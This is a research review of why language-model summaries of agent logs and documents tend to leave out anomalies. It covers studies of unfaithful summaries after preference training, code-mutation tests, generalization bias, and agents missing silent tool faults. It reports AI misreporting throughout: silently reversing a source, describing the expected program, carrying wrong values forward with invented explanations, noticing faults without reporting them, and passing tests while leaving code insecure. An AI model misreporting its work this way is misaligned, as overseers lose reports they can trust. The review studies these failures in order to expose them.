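Larger models usually had larger gaps. Llama-3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that a larger model has stronger beliefs and is better at detecting a conflict. Among finished versions, the gap on facts and mathematics alone still grew with size in four of the five open families with more than one size. It shrank slightly in the fifth, from 20.1 to 18.1 points. DeepSeek-V3 is many times larger than any of these models, yet its overall gap was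 only 15.8 points, so size can't fully explain the gap.

Training after the initial learning from text made a bigger difference. Developers usually begin this phase with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. Many then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Zahraei and colleagues tested saved versions from each stage. DPO raised the gap from 4.2 to 31.2 points for Tulu-3 70B and from 5.0 to 11.3 for OLMo-3 7B. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed the gap by less than 4 points in every case.

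DPO also changed how Tulu-3 70B was unfaithful. On dangerous or prejudiced claims, silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging, where the model expresses doubt, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

Safety material in the training data explains at most part of the gap. The researchers post-trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice, once with that material and once without. Leaving it out reduced the final gap on dangerous or prejudiced claims from 40.4 to 32.9 points, but increased the gap on facts and mathematics from 20.8 to 25.0. Even without the safety material, DPO more than doubled the gap on facts and mathematics, from 10.3 to 25.0 points. These results give developers no reason to expect that removing all safety training from a model would improve its summaries of logs.

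People and automated judges generally prefer correct answers, so a model trained on their preferences may learn to correct a source. Tulu-3's reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training, provides some evidence for this. When a document contained a changed fact, it scored the faithful response above the unfaithful one in only 23.1% of pairs. For mathematics, however, it scored the faithful response higher in most pairs, and the summaries were still less faithful when the mathematics was wrong. Zahraei and colleagues also caution that they can't separate the effect of DPO itself from the effect of the preferences used in training.

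### Reasoning before summarizing

Asking models to first write out what the document claims widened the gap in faithfulness between agreeable and disagreeable documents in 17 of the 22 models. Llama-3.1 70B's gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. For facts and mathematics, the gap grew in every model except Claude Sonnet, where it shrank only because the model also began treating true documents as unreliable. Claude's overall faithfulness fell from 66.7% to 10.3% for disagreeable documents and from 99.0% to 42.4% for agreeable ones, and it often described the source as a parody or a fabrication.

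The gap overstates this problem for some models because it gives replacing "confirmed" with "claims" the same weight as a full reversal. With reasoning, GPT-4o's rate of hedging on the changed facts and mathematics rose from 3.2% to 20.6%, while its rate of silent reversals went from 6.5% to 6.0%. In the DPO version of Tulu-3 70B, silent reversals on these documents fell from 10.9% to 3.2% while hedging increased sixfold. Reasoning mostly led these two models to express more doubt about the document, without making them misreport it more often.

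The written reasoning did not reliably reveal unfaithful summaries either. The conclusion of one document was that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children. In its reasoning, GPT-4o went through the study's design and then wrote that the results showed no evidence for this, and it repeated the error in its summary. A reader could not have detected the error from the reasoning without checking the document.

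These results may depend on the style of the documents. Zahraei and colleagues also tested 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation, which were short and informal. Seven models summarized an average of 40.9% of the posts unfaithfully, and having the models reason first lowered the rate to 30.5% in this test. Hedging was the most common fault, and only 2 of 4,592 responses were silent reversals. Log entries differ from both confident research reports and informal posts because they contain numbers with no supporting argument, and the study doesn't show how models treat such text.

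### Code summaries that describe the apparent intention

Programs are a better test of general expectations. A model may not have been trained on a particular sorting program, but it has been trained on thousands of others and can predict fairly well what each line should do. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) made use of this by borrowing mutation from software testing, where a tester deliberately puts a small fault into a working program.

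The researchers first asked a model to explain the original program in plain English. Then they changed the program's logic and asked for an explanation of the new version in a fresh session, so that the model couldn't refer back to its first answer. The model passed if a person comparing the two explanations could tell what had changed.

The main test on human-written code used three altered versions of each of 50 short Python programs, 150 in all. GPT-4 passed on 74 of them, or 49.3%. GPT-5.2, a much newer model, passed on 85.3%. The table gives the results by kind of change. The examples come from an earlier test, and GPT-4 missed all three.

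| Kind of change | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement: remove, repeat or move a line | A sorting program no longer advances one of its counters | 46.0% | 76% |
| Decision: change an operator | A program multiplies two numbers that it should divide | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Value: change a constant or parameter | A function that should return the smallest item returns the last one | 58.0% | 92.0% |

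The earlier test used 12 programs, written largely by GPT-4 itself, and 324 altered versions. GPT-4 passed on 38.9% of the versions overall, with 76.5% for single functions but only 17.3% for programs with several interacting parts running at once. The position of the change, in the first, middle or last third of the program, made no significant difference, so the "lost in the middle" effect doesn't explain these failures, although a program of around a hundred lines is much shorter than most agent logs.

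In many of the failures, GPT-4 described the program it expected. When Khatib and colleagues deleted the line that advances the counter, its explanation still included that step, which is a standard part of the algorithm. When they replaced the division with a multiplication, it still described a division. These errors resemble the import summary claiming that all 48,210 records arrived, because in both cases the model's input plainly contradicts what it wrote.

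Labels made this worse. One function originally printed each customer's name and wallet balance. The altered version printed the contents of the customer's shopping cart instead of the balance but kept the label "Wallet: ", and GPT-4 reported that it printed wallet balances. Logs contain many such labels. A programmer writes the message "Import complete" before the program ever runs, and the message appears whether or not every row arrived.

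Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) in effect ran the opposite experiment in *When Names Disappear*, replacing the names of variables, functions and classes without changing what the programs did. On code with descriptive names, the score for GPT-4o's summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. With the original names it recognized a Minesweeper game, but without them it just described the code line by line. On competition code, where most names are only a letter or two, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. A human reader would also find the code harder to understand without descriptive names, so the drop doesn't show that the model ignored the code. Together with the wallet example, though, it suggests that when a name and the code disagree, the summary may well follow the name.

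GPT-5.2's improvement seems to contradict Zahraei and colleagues, who found that more capable models were usually less faithful. Different scoring partly explains this. In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2 caught a change, it called the code wrong, with words such as "bug" or "incorrect". Khatib and colleagues count that as a success because the reader learns about the change. In the paired-document study, a summary that called a claim "incorrect" would have counted as unfaithful. A strong expectation can help a model spot an anomaly, and for logs, a summary that calls an unexpected line wrong is probably better than one that omits it. But the model may also call a deliberate filter a bug.

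The comparison is limited because one person scored all the results for the 50 human-written programs, and those programs were mostly single functions, the easiest kind in the earlier test. GPT-5.2 has not been tested on the complicated programs that GPT-4 explained worst.

Some of GPT-4's explanations failed because they were too general to reveal the change, so the 49.3% figure doesn't mean that half were false. In one program, a function should look up and return the group an item belongs to, but the altered version returned nothing. Both explanations described how the function searches but not what it returns. Khatib and colleagues count both this kind of omission and false descriptions as failures, and they don't report how often each occurred. A log summary with the same fault would list the import among the completed steps without mentioning a row count.

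## Why does condensing a record favour the typical over the unusual?

A good summary of a log should consist mostly of what its reader could not have guessed. Information theory measures how hard an event was to guess by its surprisal. If a reader gave the event a probability p beforehand, its surprisal in bits is

surprisal = −log₂ p

The result of a fair coin toss has a surprisal of one bit, and an event the reader was certain of has none.

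Suppose a log records 400 events, and the reader knows that such events go as expected 99.5% of the time. In this run, 398 go as expected and two do not.

| Events | Number | Probability of each | Surprisal of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As expected | 398 | 0.995 | 0.007 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Anomalies | 2 | 0.005 | 7.6 bits | 15.3 bits |

The two anomalies are 0.5% of the events but carry 84% of the information, assuming events are independent. In real logs, one failure often causes another. Readers can infer the routine events from general knowledge, so most of a short summary should describe the anomalies.

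Graves, Ning and Basu (2019), in *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results*, measure the loss from omitting a fact from a summary. They assume a reader who knows how often each event happens and uses those frequencies to fill in whatever the summary leaves out. The loss is the fact's importance multiplied by the probability that the reader, after reading the summary, gives to its being false. In the example, the loss from omitting a routine event is 0.005 times its importance, because the reader assumes it happened anyway. The loss from omitting an anomaly is 0.995 times its importance, or 199 times as much if the two events matter equally.

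Unusual events often don't matter equally. In Graves and colleagues' example of a weather report, smog may be rarer than a typhoon, but the typhoon is more important to mention. A log can also contain a very rare but harmless warning, which a summary should omit before it omits the fact that customer records are missing.

In its simplest form, the model in Peyrard's *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (2018) scores a piece of information by dividing its share of the source by its share of the reader's background knowledge. Suppose routine successes make up 99.5% of the customer-import log and 99.5% of what the reader expects. Their score is 1. If the missing rows make up 0.25% of the log and 0.0025% of what the reader expects, their score is 100. Without the division, the routine successes would score 398 times as high as the missing rows. Peyrard notes that many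 older summarizers left out the division and looked only for the most frequent topics, which in a log are the routine ones.

Both formulas need a good estimate of what usually happens, and language models have one. But a model may use it to decide what to write, rather than what to leave out, as an ideal summarizer would.

### Lost qualifications in summaries of science

The most direct evidence that models drop the unusual part of a text comes from summaries of scientific research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they condensed. They checked whether the summaries had broadened the conclusions by dropping a quantity or a limit on whom the result covers, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

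One abstract reported a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people. A weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks but did not affect body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had 26 to 73 more broad conclusions than the abstracts, depending on the model and prompt. Most of the errors made a conclusion broader rather than narrower. With a simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 restricted conclusions and narrowed only 3 of the 20 broad ones. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

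The need to drop qualifications to save space can't be the whole explanation. Peters and Chin-Yee tested this on 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Press officers might have done worse than these specialists, however.

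Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies did not help either, and roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. For DeepSeek, the increase in broad conclusions over the original abstracts rose from 26 to 67 percentage points, while for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the odds rose overall because mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely.

All ten models date from early 2025 or before. The measure also counts changing "was associated" to "is associated" as broadening, even if the summary omits no exception. The cases most like summarizing a log are those where the summary drops a limit such as "over 26 weeks".

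### The pull of ordinary wording

A language model learns to give a high probability to text that resembles its training data. Most reports of finished jobs in that data presumably describe success, so "Every step finished without an error" is a likely sentence even without the log. A sentence about 16,306 unexplained rows is less likely because few reports contain anything like it. Having the log in the prompt makes the accurate sentence more likely, but experiments are needed to determine whether it becomes likely enough for the model to write it.

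Experimental results so far are mixed. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that summaries changed the sentiment of their source in 21.86% of cases. If summaries drift towards a bland average, most of these changes should be towards neutral. This was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries of product reviews, where 11.3% moved to neutral and 3.1% moved away from it. For news interviews the figures were 13.1% and 11.5%, so there was little net drift. The four models in the study were small or old, and another model classified the sentiment.

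One of Peters and Chin-Yee's results is evidence that likely wording is not the main cause of broad conclusions. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model almost always picks the likeliest next word. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, which suggests that the likeliest wording in those summaries was more often the careful one.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

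When asked five times for a joke about cars, a model gave the same joke about a fork in the road each time. Researchers call this narrowing of a model's answers mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, who report the example, trace it partly to the people whose preferences developers use in training. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and they model a rater's score as

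score = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model) + noise

The base model is the model before preference training, and its probabilities are used to measure how typical an answer is. If α is above zero, raters reward typical text even when it is no better than other text.

To estimate α, the researchers used a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and each standard deviation of extra typicality raised an answer's odds of winning the comparison by 42 to 47%.

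In four more datasets, including one of people's choices between summaries, base models also gave the preferred text the higher probability more often than chance, by 4 to 12 percentage points. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not match the texts for correctness, so the preferred text may simply have been better.

The formula also predicts what training does to a model. The usual method maximizes the score but penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

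(base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Suppose the base model, having read the import log, gives a probability of 80% to a summary that omits the gap and 20% to one that reports it. A rater who hasn't opened the log thinks both are equally good, so only the first factor matters. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the odds in favour of the summary that omits the gap rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. A rater who had checked the log would give the summary that reports the gap a higher score for quality, and a large enough difference in scores would make that summary the more probable one.

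The example holds only if the base model gives the wrong summary a higher probability than the accurate one, even with the log in its prompt. If the accurate summary is more probable, the same training makes it still more probable. Zhang and colleagues established that raters have the bias and derived how it reduces variety, but they did not test whether it makes summaries leave out anomalies. The loss of faithfulness that Zahraei and colleagues measured after DPO is consistent with that effect but could have other causes.

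Mode collapse varies between models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in over 94% of calls. It attributes this to training after the base stage. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match. In some model families, variety shrinks most during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

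Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a related cause for their results, which is that raters may reward confident statements that apply widely. They did not test this, but they support it by pointing out that ChatGPT-4.5, then still a research preview, broadened fewer conclusions than most other new models. However, the Claude models were finished products and did about as well or better.

### Summaries that are useful but invented

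People often judge a summary by whether it helps them do something, and invented text can pass that test. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a running summary, which a model rewrites each time new material arrives. The summarizer sees its previous summary, the last action and the newest observation, and writes a new summary of at most K tokens. A second model, whose weights stay fixed during training, acts on only the summary and the latest observation.

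The first result limits how much the second model can lose by working from a summary:

expected loss ≤ √2 × R / (1 − γ)² × √I

R is the largest reward available in one step, and γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. I is the largest amount of information about the task, at any single step, that the full history contains and the summary lacks. If the summary keeps everything relevant, I is zero and nothing is lost. But the bound is very loose. With R = 1 and the experiments' γ of 0.9, it is larger than any possible loss unless I is below about 0.03 bits. It is more useful for deciding what a summary should preserve than for predicting how much reward a poor one will lose.

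The bound suggests training the summarizer to write whatever best predicts the information the task needs, such as the answers to a set of questions. Jeong and colleagues' lemma shows why this goal isn't enough on its own. The answers usually take up only a small part of the budget, and the model can fill the rest with fluent text from its prior. This doesn't change the score, because the answers remain just as easy to predict.

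Suppose the summary of the customer import is tested only on whether the report exists. "The agent imported all 48,210 customer records, removed duplicates and built the report" would get a perfect score despite its error. A question about the number of customers in the new database would expose the error, but someone has to think of asking it. The argument for the lemma is informal rather than a full proof, and it shows only that such a goal doesn't penalize invention, so the tendency towards the expected story has to come from the model's prior.

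Their remedy is a second term, which ties each summary to its input. For every token, a separate model compares two probabilities:

score = log(probability given the input) − log(probability without the input)

As an invented example, a model that has the log might give "31,904" a probability of 0.5, while one without the log gives it 0.00001, a difference of 15.6 bits. For "successfully", the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.5, a difference of about 0.3 bits. The term therefore rewards the surprising details that an ideal summary contains. It would probably help less against a summary that explains the gap away, because the false explanation uses counts and steps that really are in the log.

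Jeong and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on two tasks. In the first, the summarizer read a scientific paper in up to 25 pieces of about 500 tokens each, keeping a summary of at most 500 tokens. The second model then answered five multiple-choice questions from the final summary. It lost a third of a point for each wrong answer and nothing for replying that the summary lacked the information. In the second task, the summarizer tracked a simulated user's goals and preferences during a conversation. GPT-4.1 checked the claims in the final summaries against the sources.

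| Training | Papers: score on questions | Papers: claims contradicted | Conversations: claims contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, only a prompt | 31.3% | 0.50% | 11.04% |
| Final task reward | 54.4% | 0.65% | 7.04% |
| Task reward and prediction term | 51.5% | 0.56% | 6.48% |
| Task reward, prediction term and input term | 66.4% | 1.06% | 4.27% |

In conversations, adding the input term cut contradictions from 6.48% to 4.27%, as expected from the lemma. In summaries of papers, contradictions rose from 0.56% to 1.06%, though both rates are very low. The version with only the prediction term added also contradicted the conversation less often than the untrained model did, so training for prediction did not make invention worse in practice. But that version also received the task reward, and the lemma describes a model whose only goal is prediction. None of the versions was trained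 that way.

The version trained with only the task reward wrote summaries that were rated more useful but less truthful than those from the version trained with all three parts of the reward. GPT-4.1 compared each version's summaries of conversations with the untrained model's. It rated the task-only version's final summaries more useful in 79.8% of comparisons and more truthful in 69.8%, against 73.8% and 72.4% for the version with all three parts. The difference in truthfulness was larger after five turns, at 70.5% against 78.6%. Early in a conversation the user has revealed little, and a confident guess about what they want can look helpful.

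### Why a dropped detail cannot return

A running summary can also lose details permanently, regardless of anyone's preferences. Each update uses only the previous summary and the newest part of the log, so a lost detail can be recovered only if the log repeats it. This follows from the data processing inequality in information theory, which states that processing a message cannot add information about its origin. The same limit applies when one model retells another's summary.

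Small risks of losing a detail therefore add up over repeated updates. Suppose a model updates its summary after every 20 lines of the 400-line import log. The model first reads line 212 in the eleventh update, so it has to include the detail in that update and keep it through the nine that follow. If each update has a 95% chance of keeping the detail, the chance that it reaches the final summary is only about 60%.

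Lack of space makes this worse if the model doesn't plan ahead. Jeong and colleagues show that a summarizer which makes each update as informative as possible on its own can fill all the available space with details from the first piece of text. It must then either ignore what comes later or delete something it may need. They also trained a version to imitate the best of eight candidate updates at each step, with candidates judged only on that step. It scored 29.1% on the questions about papers, slightly below the untrained model.

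A separate test covered only technical details from the third to seventh pieces of a paper, which the summary had to retain through 13 to 22 further updates. The untrained model scored 17.4%, the version with only the task reward scored 32.2%, and the version with all three parts scored 48.6%. Rewarding the summarizer at each step for keeping relevant details helped, but even the best version lost many of them.

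In the customer import, a later line may well repeat that duplicate removal started with 31,904 rows, but no later step needs to log that the import read 48,210 rows. If a single update drops the 48,210 figure, the model can't report the shortfall in the final summary and has no evidence left against the expected story.

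## Do models notice a failure that raises no error?

To report the missing customers, a model must notice that 31,904 rows are too few. Researchers have tested this kind of noticing mainly by breaking agents' tools and watching how the agents respond. These tests are closer to an agent reading line 212 during the import than to a separate model summarizing the log afterwards. Still, an agent that misses a fault during a run is unlikely to mention it at the end.

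### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's answer, which was always wrong. The answer had one wrong digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign. Models often copied it, sometimes with an invented justification, and did far worse than they had without a calculator. In some trials, the prompt warned that the tool could be wrong and asked the model to check the tool's answer.

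| Model | Right answers, no warning | Right answers, with warning | Right verdicts, no warning | Right verdicts, with warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 53% | 79% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 82% | 92% | 95% |
| Command-R | 16% | 14% | 62% | 64% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 76% | 83% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 84% | 90% | 92% | 94% |

The last two columns come from an easier test, in which the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output. Half the outputs were correct, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 judged 79% of the outputs correctly but got only 23% of the sums right when it had to produce the answer itself. Rejecting a number is easier than working out the correct one, but models also went along with wrong outputs for sums they could solve unaided. When warned, the smaller models also started rejecting many correct outputs.

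Whether the models rejected a wrong output depended more on how many characters had changed than on how far off the number was. They caught far fewer errors in answers above a million. The larger models rejected most wrong outputs even for sums they couldn't solve. A model can at least estimate a sum, but it can't estimate how many customers an old system holds, so on line 212 it has to compare the two counts.

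### One fault in a longer task

Unlike a model asked to judge a single number, an agent in the middle of a job isn't told where to look for a fault. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put one fault at a time into 24 simulated multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files.

The loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the silent fault, the call succeeded and returned a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content. For example, a number was 20 to 60% off, or a list lacked one of its items. The simulated system was still in the state that a normal call would have produced. The fault occurred once, usually early, and later calls worked normally.

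Kraishan ran 1,920 trials on six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning before answering. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

Another language model scored the rest. It read one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It wasn't told which trials contained a fault. For trials without a fault, it judged a call from the middle of the run.

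| Condition | Trials | Agent reported a problem | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8 to 36.5% |
| Silent fault | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7 to 71.2% |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 88.0 to 94.5% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 86.5 to 95.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 86.3 to 95.4% |

Overall, agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of trials with a silent one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so silent faults raised the rate by only 32.0 percentage points, compared with 64.5 for loud faults. If agents would have reported a problem in 26.8% of the faulty trials even without the fault, silent faults prompted a report in about 44% of the remaining trials and loud faults in about 88%.

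Some of the silent faults may have been impossible to notice. If a tool returns a share price that is 20% too low, there may be nothing else in the conversation to contradict it. Other faults left evidence, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. The results don't separate these cases, so we can't tell from them how often an agent catches a silent fault when it has evidence of one, as a reader of line 212 would have.

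Agents that missed a wrong value carried it forward, and sometimes reconciled it with what the conversation had already established. This resembles the import summary that attributes the missing rows to the removal of duplicates. Kraishan tried to count such explanations separately, but the scoring model and a human coder disagreed too often (kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed in 85.9% of 92 trials (kappa of 0.69) on the simpler question of whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. That agreement is good enough to support a difference of 32 points, though only one person did the human coding.

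The score depends on what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it gets the same score as one that missed it. The two cases also look the same to someone who reads only the agent's report, but a developer would want to tell them apart because they need different fixes.

Silent faults hardly changed the final state of the simulated system. That state matched the one from a fault-free run by the same model in 60.4% of these trials, and two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. Kraishan points out that a wrong value that an agent only reads affects its report but not its actions on the system. A check of the final state would therefore miss many of these errors.

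### Reasoning and reminders

Across 450 matched pairs of trials with loud or silent faults, reasoning models reported a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than non-reasoning versions from the same family. The difference was clearest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points. For Claude it was 6.2 points and depended on the method of analysis, and for DeepSeek it was 4.0 points and not statistically significant. Reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often but completed no more tasks. Some may have recognized a fault while reasoning privately and not mentioned it, so the gap in noticing may be smaller than the gap in reporting.

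Reminding the models to check results didn't help either. In 480 of the trials, the prompt told the two Claude versions to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. They reported 59.6% of silent faults with this instruction and 60.6% without it.

The warning about the calculator had worked much better for most models. Kraishan suggests this is because Sun and colleagues asked models to judge one output, while these agents had to notice the fault as they carried out a plan. The calculator warning also differed in wording, because it said the tool could be wrong, whereas Kraishan's line only asked for a check. Kraishan tested only one sentence on two versions of one model, so the result is weak evidence about reminders in general.

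### Obvious faults and newer models

All six of Kraishan's models are older and weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that each require a chain of tool calls, and runs every task once without a fault and four times with one. The instructions for generating its silent faults required errors that a reader could detect by common sense alone. For example, a tool might return a negative price, a total of ten for a list of two items, or a confirmed booking without a booking number.

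The table shows task completion rates for five of the models. Calling the tool again would have cleared the fault in both kinds of faulty run shown.

| Model | No fault | Loud fault | Silent fault | Silent fault, with a prompt about failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 8.0% | 14.8% |
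| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3% | 42.5% | 4.8% | 11.3% |

The prompt about failures contained a warning that tools might return unexpected data, an instruction to consider whether the expected fields were present and the values reasonable, and permission to stop and report a failed step. It was much more specific than Kraishan's reminder and helped most of the models, especially Gemini. Even with this prompt, the agents' recovery rate was 37 points lower for silent faults than for loud ones, averaged over all nine models and over temporary and permanent faults.

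Among the six models with public weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of about 18 points in tasks completed without a fault, but only about 5 points in recovery from faults. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a set of 15,456 test cases, also reports especially sharp drops in performance when the fault is in a tool's output.

Zhu and colleagues measured recovery, so an agent that saw the negative price but didn't try again counts as a failure. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) ran newer DeepSeek and Qwen models on difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. The agents completed 10.9% of the tasks unaided and 28.1% when an automatic notice named the suspicious property and listed other tools to try. In a separate control, a notice without the list of tools did no better than no notice. Poor noticing alone therefore can't explain the low completion rates,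 because agents that had been told about a fault often failed too.

The newest results come from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. Agents had to count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions, using a service that sometimes ignored or misread a condition. They could detect the fault only by making extra queries and checking the counts against each other. Three GPT-5.6 models gave a wrong count in 59.0 to 89.4% of the faulty runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of wrong counts, although it was right 98.6% of the time when the service worked. These figures show that a capable agent will usually pass on a plausible number without testing it, not that the models read carelessly.

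The study also found that such faults are common outside the laboratory. Of 15 public research services, 10 ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned the same count as with no filter. One of these counts was 691 times too large.

### Searching a record for errors

A model that summarizes a log reads a finished record rather than carrying out a task itself. The closest evidence on whether models notice errors in that situation comes from data tables. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 60 tables with errors such as missing values, outliers and contradictory entries. The models had to list every row with an error that could affect the answer to a given question. The researchers then moved the faulty rows without changing anything else.

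| Model | All faulty rows found, rows near the top | All faulty rows found, rows near the bottom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% |

Even when told to look for errors, models missed at least one faulty row in more than a quarter of the tables, regardless of position. The measure is lenient in that it did not penalize models for listing correct rows as faulty. Spreading the faulty rows out instead of keeping them close together lowered the share of tables in which models found them all by a further 7.9 to 16.2 points.

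A model can detect the shortfall from line 212 alone, but it also needs a later line to rule out the removal of duplicates as the cause. If logs are like these tables, models will miss the second inference more often than the first.

A model may notice an error and still not correct for it. When Zhang and colleagues marked the verified errors in 154 tables and asked models to correct or exclude them, the accuracy of the models' answers hardly changed. When the models could run code, their accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 points higher on tables with the errors already repaired than on the marked tables.

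*TrustDABench* (2026), a data-analysis benchmark, includes two examples of models that noticed a problem in the data but mishandled it. GLM-5.2 had to calculate how fast CO2 levels rose from data that contained two conflicting measurements for the same moment. It noticed the duplicate, checked that every value was a number and none was missing, and then used both measurements. Qwen3.6-27B had to compare two lists of people but had only one of the files. It noted this, then treated the missing list as empty. Both models replaced the question raised by the problem with an easier one and gave an answer that looked ordinary.

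### How often runs fail silently

No study gives a general rate of silent failure, and a rate from one kind of work wouldn't carry over to another. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write or repair security-sensitive code. They counted code as a silent failure if it ran and passed the available tests but was still insecure. In one case, an agent had to fix a program that built a system command from a user's input. The agent added a check on the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The code still passed because the tests used only harmless input.

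In 1,030 runs, automatic security checks flagged 252 results that had passed the tests, and manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures, or 16.5% of all runs. In 39 of the 170, the agent had tried to fix the weakness but hadn't fully closed it. The percentage applies only to this sample, because the researchers chose tasks partly to find more examples of particular failures, and every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The count also excludes any flaws that the automatic checks missed.

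Several of the systems included a second model that reviewed the first one's work. In the confirmed cases, this reviewer rarely flagged the flaw. This matters for summaries because a separate summarizer also reads another model's work. But runs in which a reviewer caught a flaw and the agent fixed it would not be among the 170, so the finding makes reviewers look worse than they are.

Other examples come from data preparation and are closer to the customer import:

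- *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes an agent that joined tables in a way that keeps only matching rows. The operation succeeded, and a whole year of data disappeared.
- In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), a program mistook the first row of a data file for column names. The merge that followed produced a table 260 times too large and raised no error.
- In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), the weakest of the tested models wrote scripts that ran without warnings and produced plausible survey data. A cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed a coding error that changed an estimated effect on income from −£38.64 to £10.60.

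Comparing row counts would probably have caught the first two, as it would for line 212. It would have missed the third, where all the rows were there but some values were wrong.

In long-running systems, people often discover the silent failures. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, found that someone reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures in one personal-assistant system, while its 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most of them. If that person reads only a summary, and the summary describes an ordinary run, they can't catch the failure either.

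### Lines that never reach the model

A summarizer may also miss line 212 because it never receives that line. Large systems produce more log text than a model can usefully read, and the most informative events are often rare or buried among routine messages, as Ma and colleagues note. Many log-analysis systems therefore select which lines the model reads.

*MicroRCA-Agent* (2025), which looks for the causes of faults in cloud software, keeps log entries that contain "error" and removes entries about normal operation. *LogSage* (2025) diagnoses failures in the automated building and release of software. It searches for words such as "fatal", "fail", "panic" and "error", but also keeps lines from the end of the log and lines that differ from recent successful runs. Its designers warn that selecting by keywords alone can remove important context and leave the model to guess.

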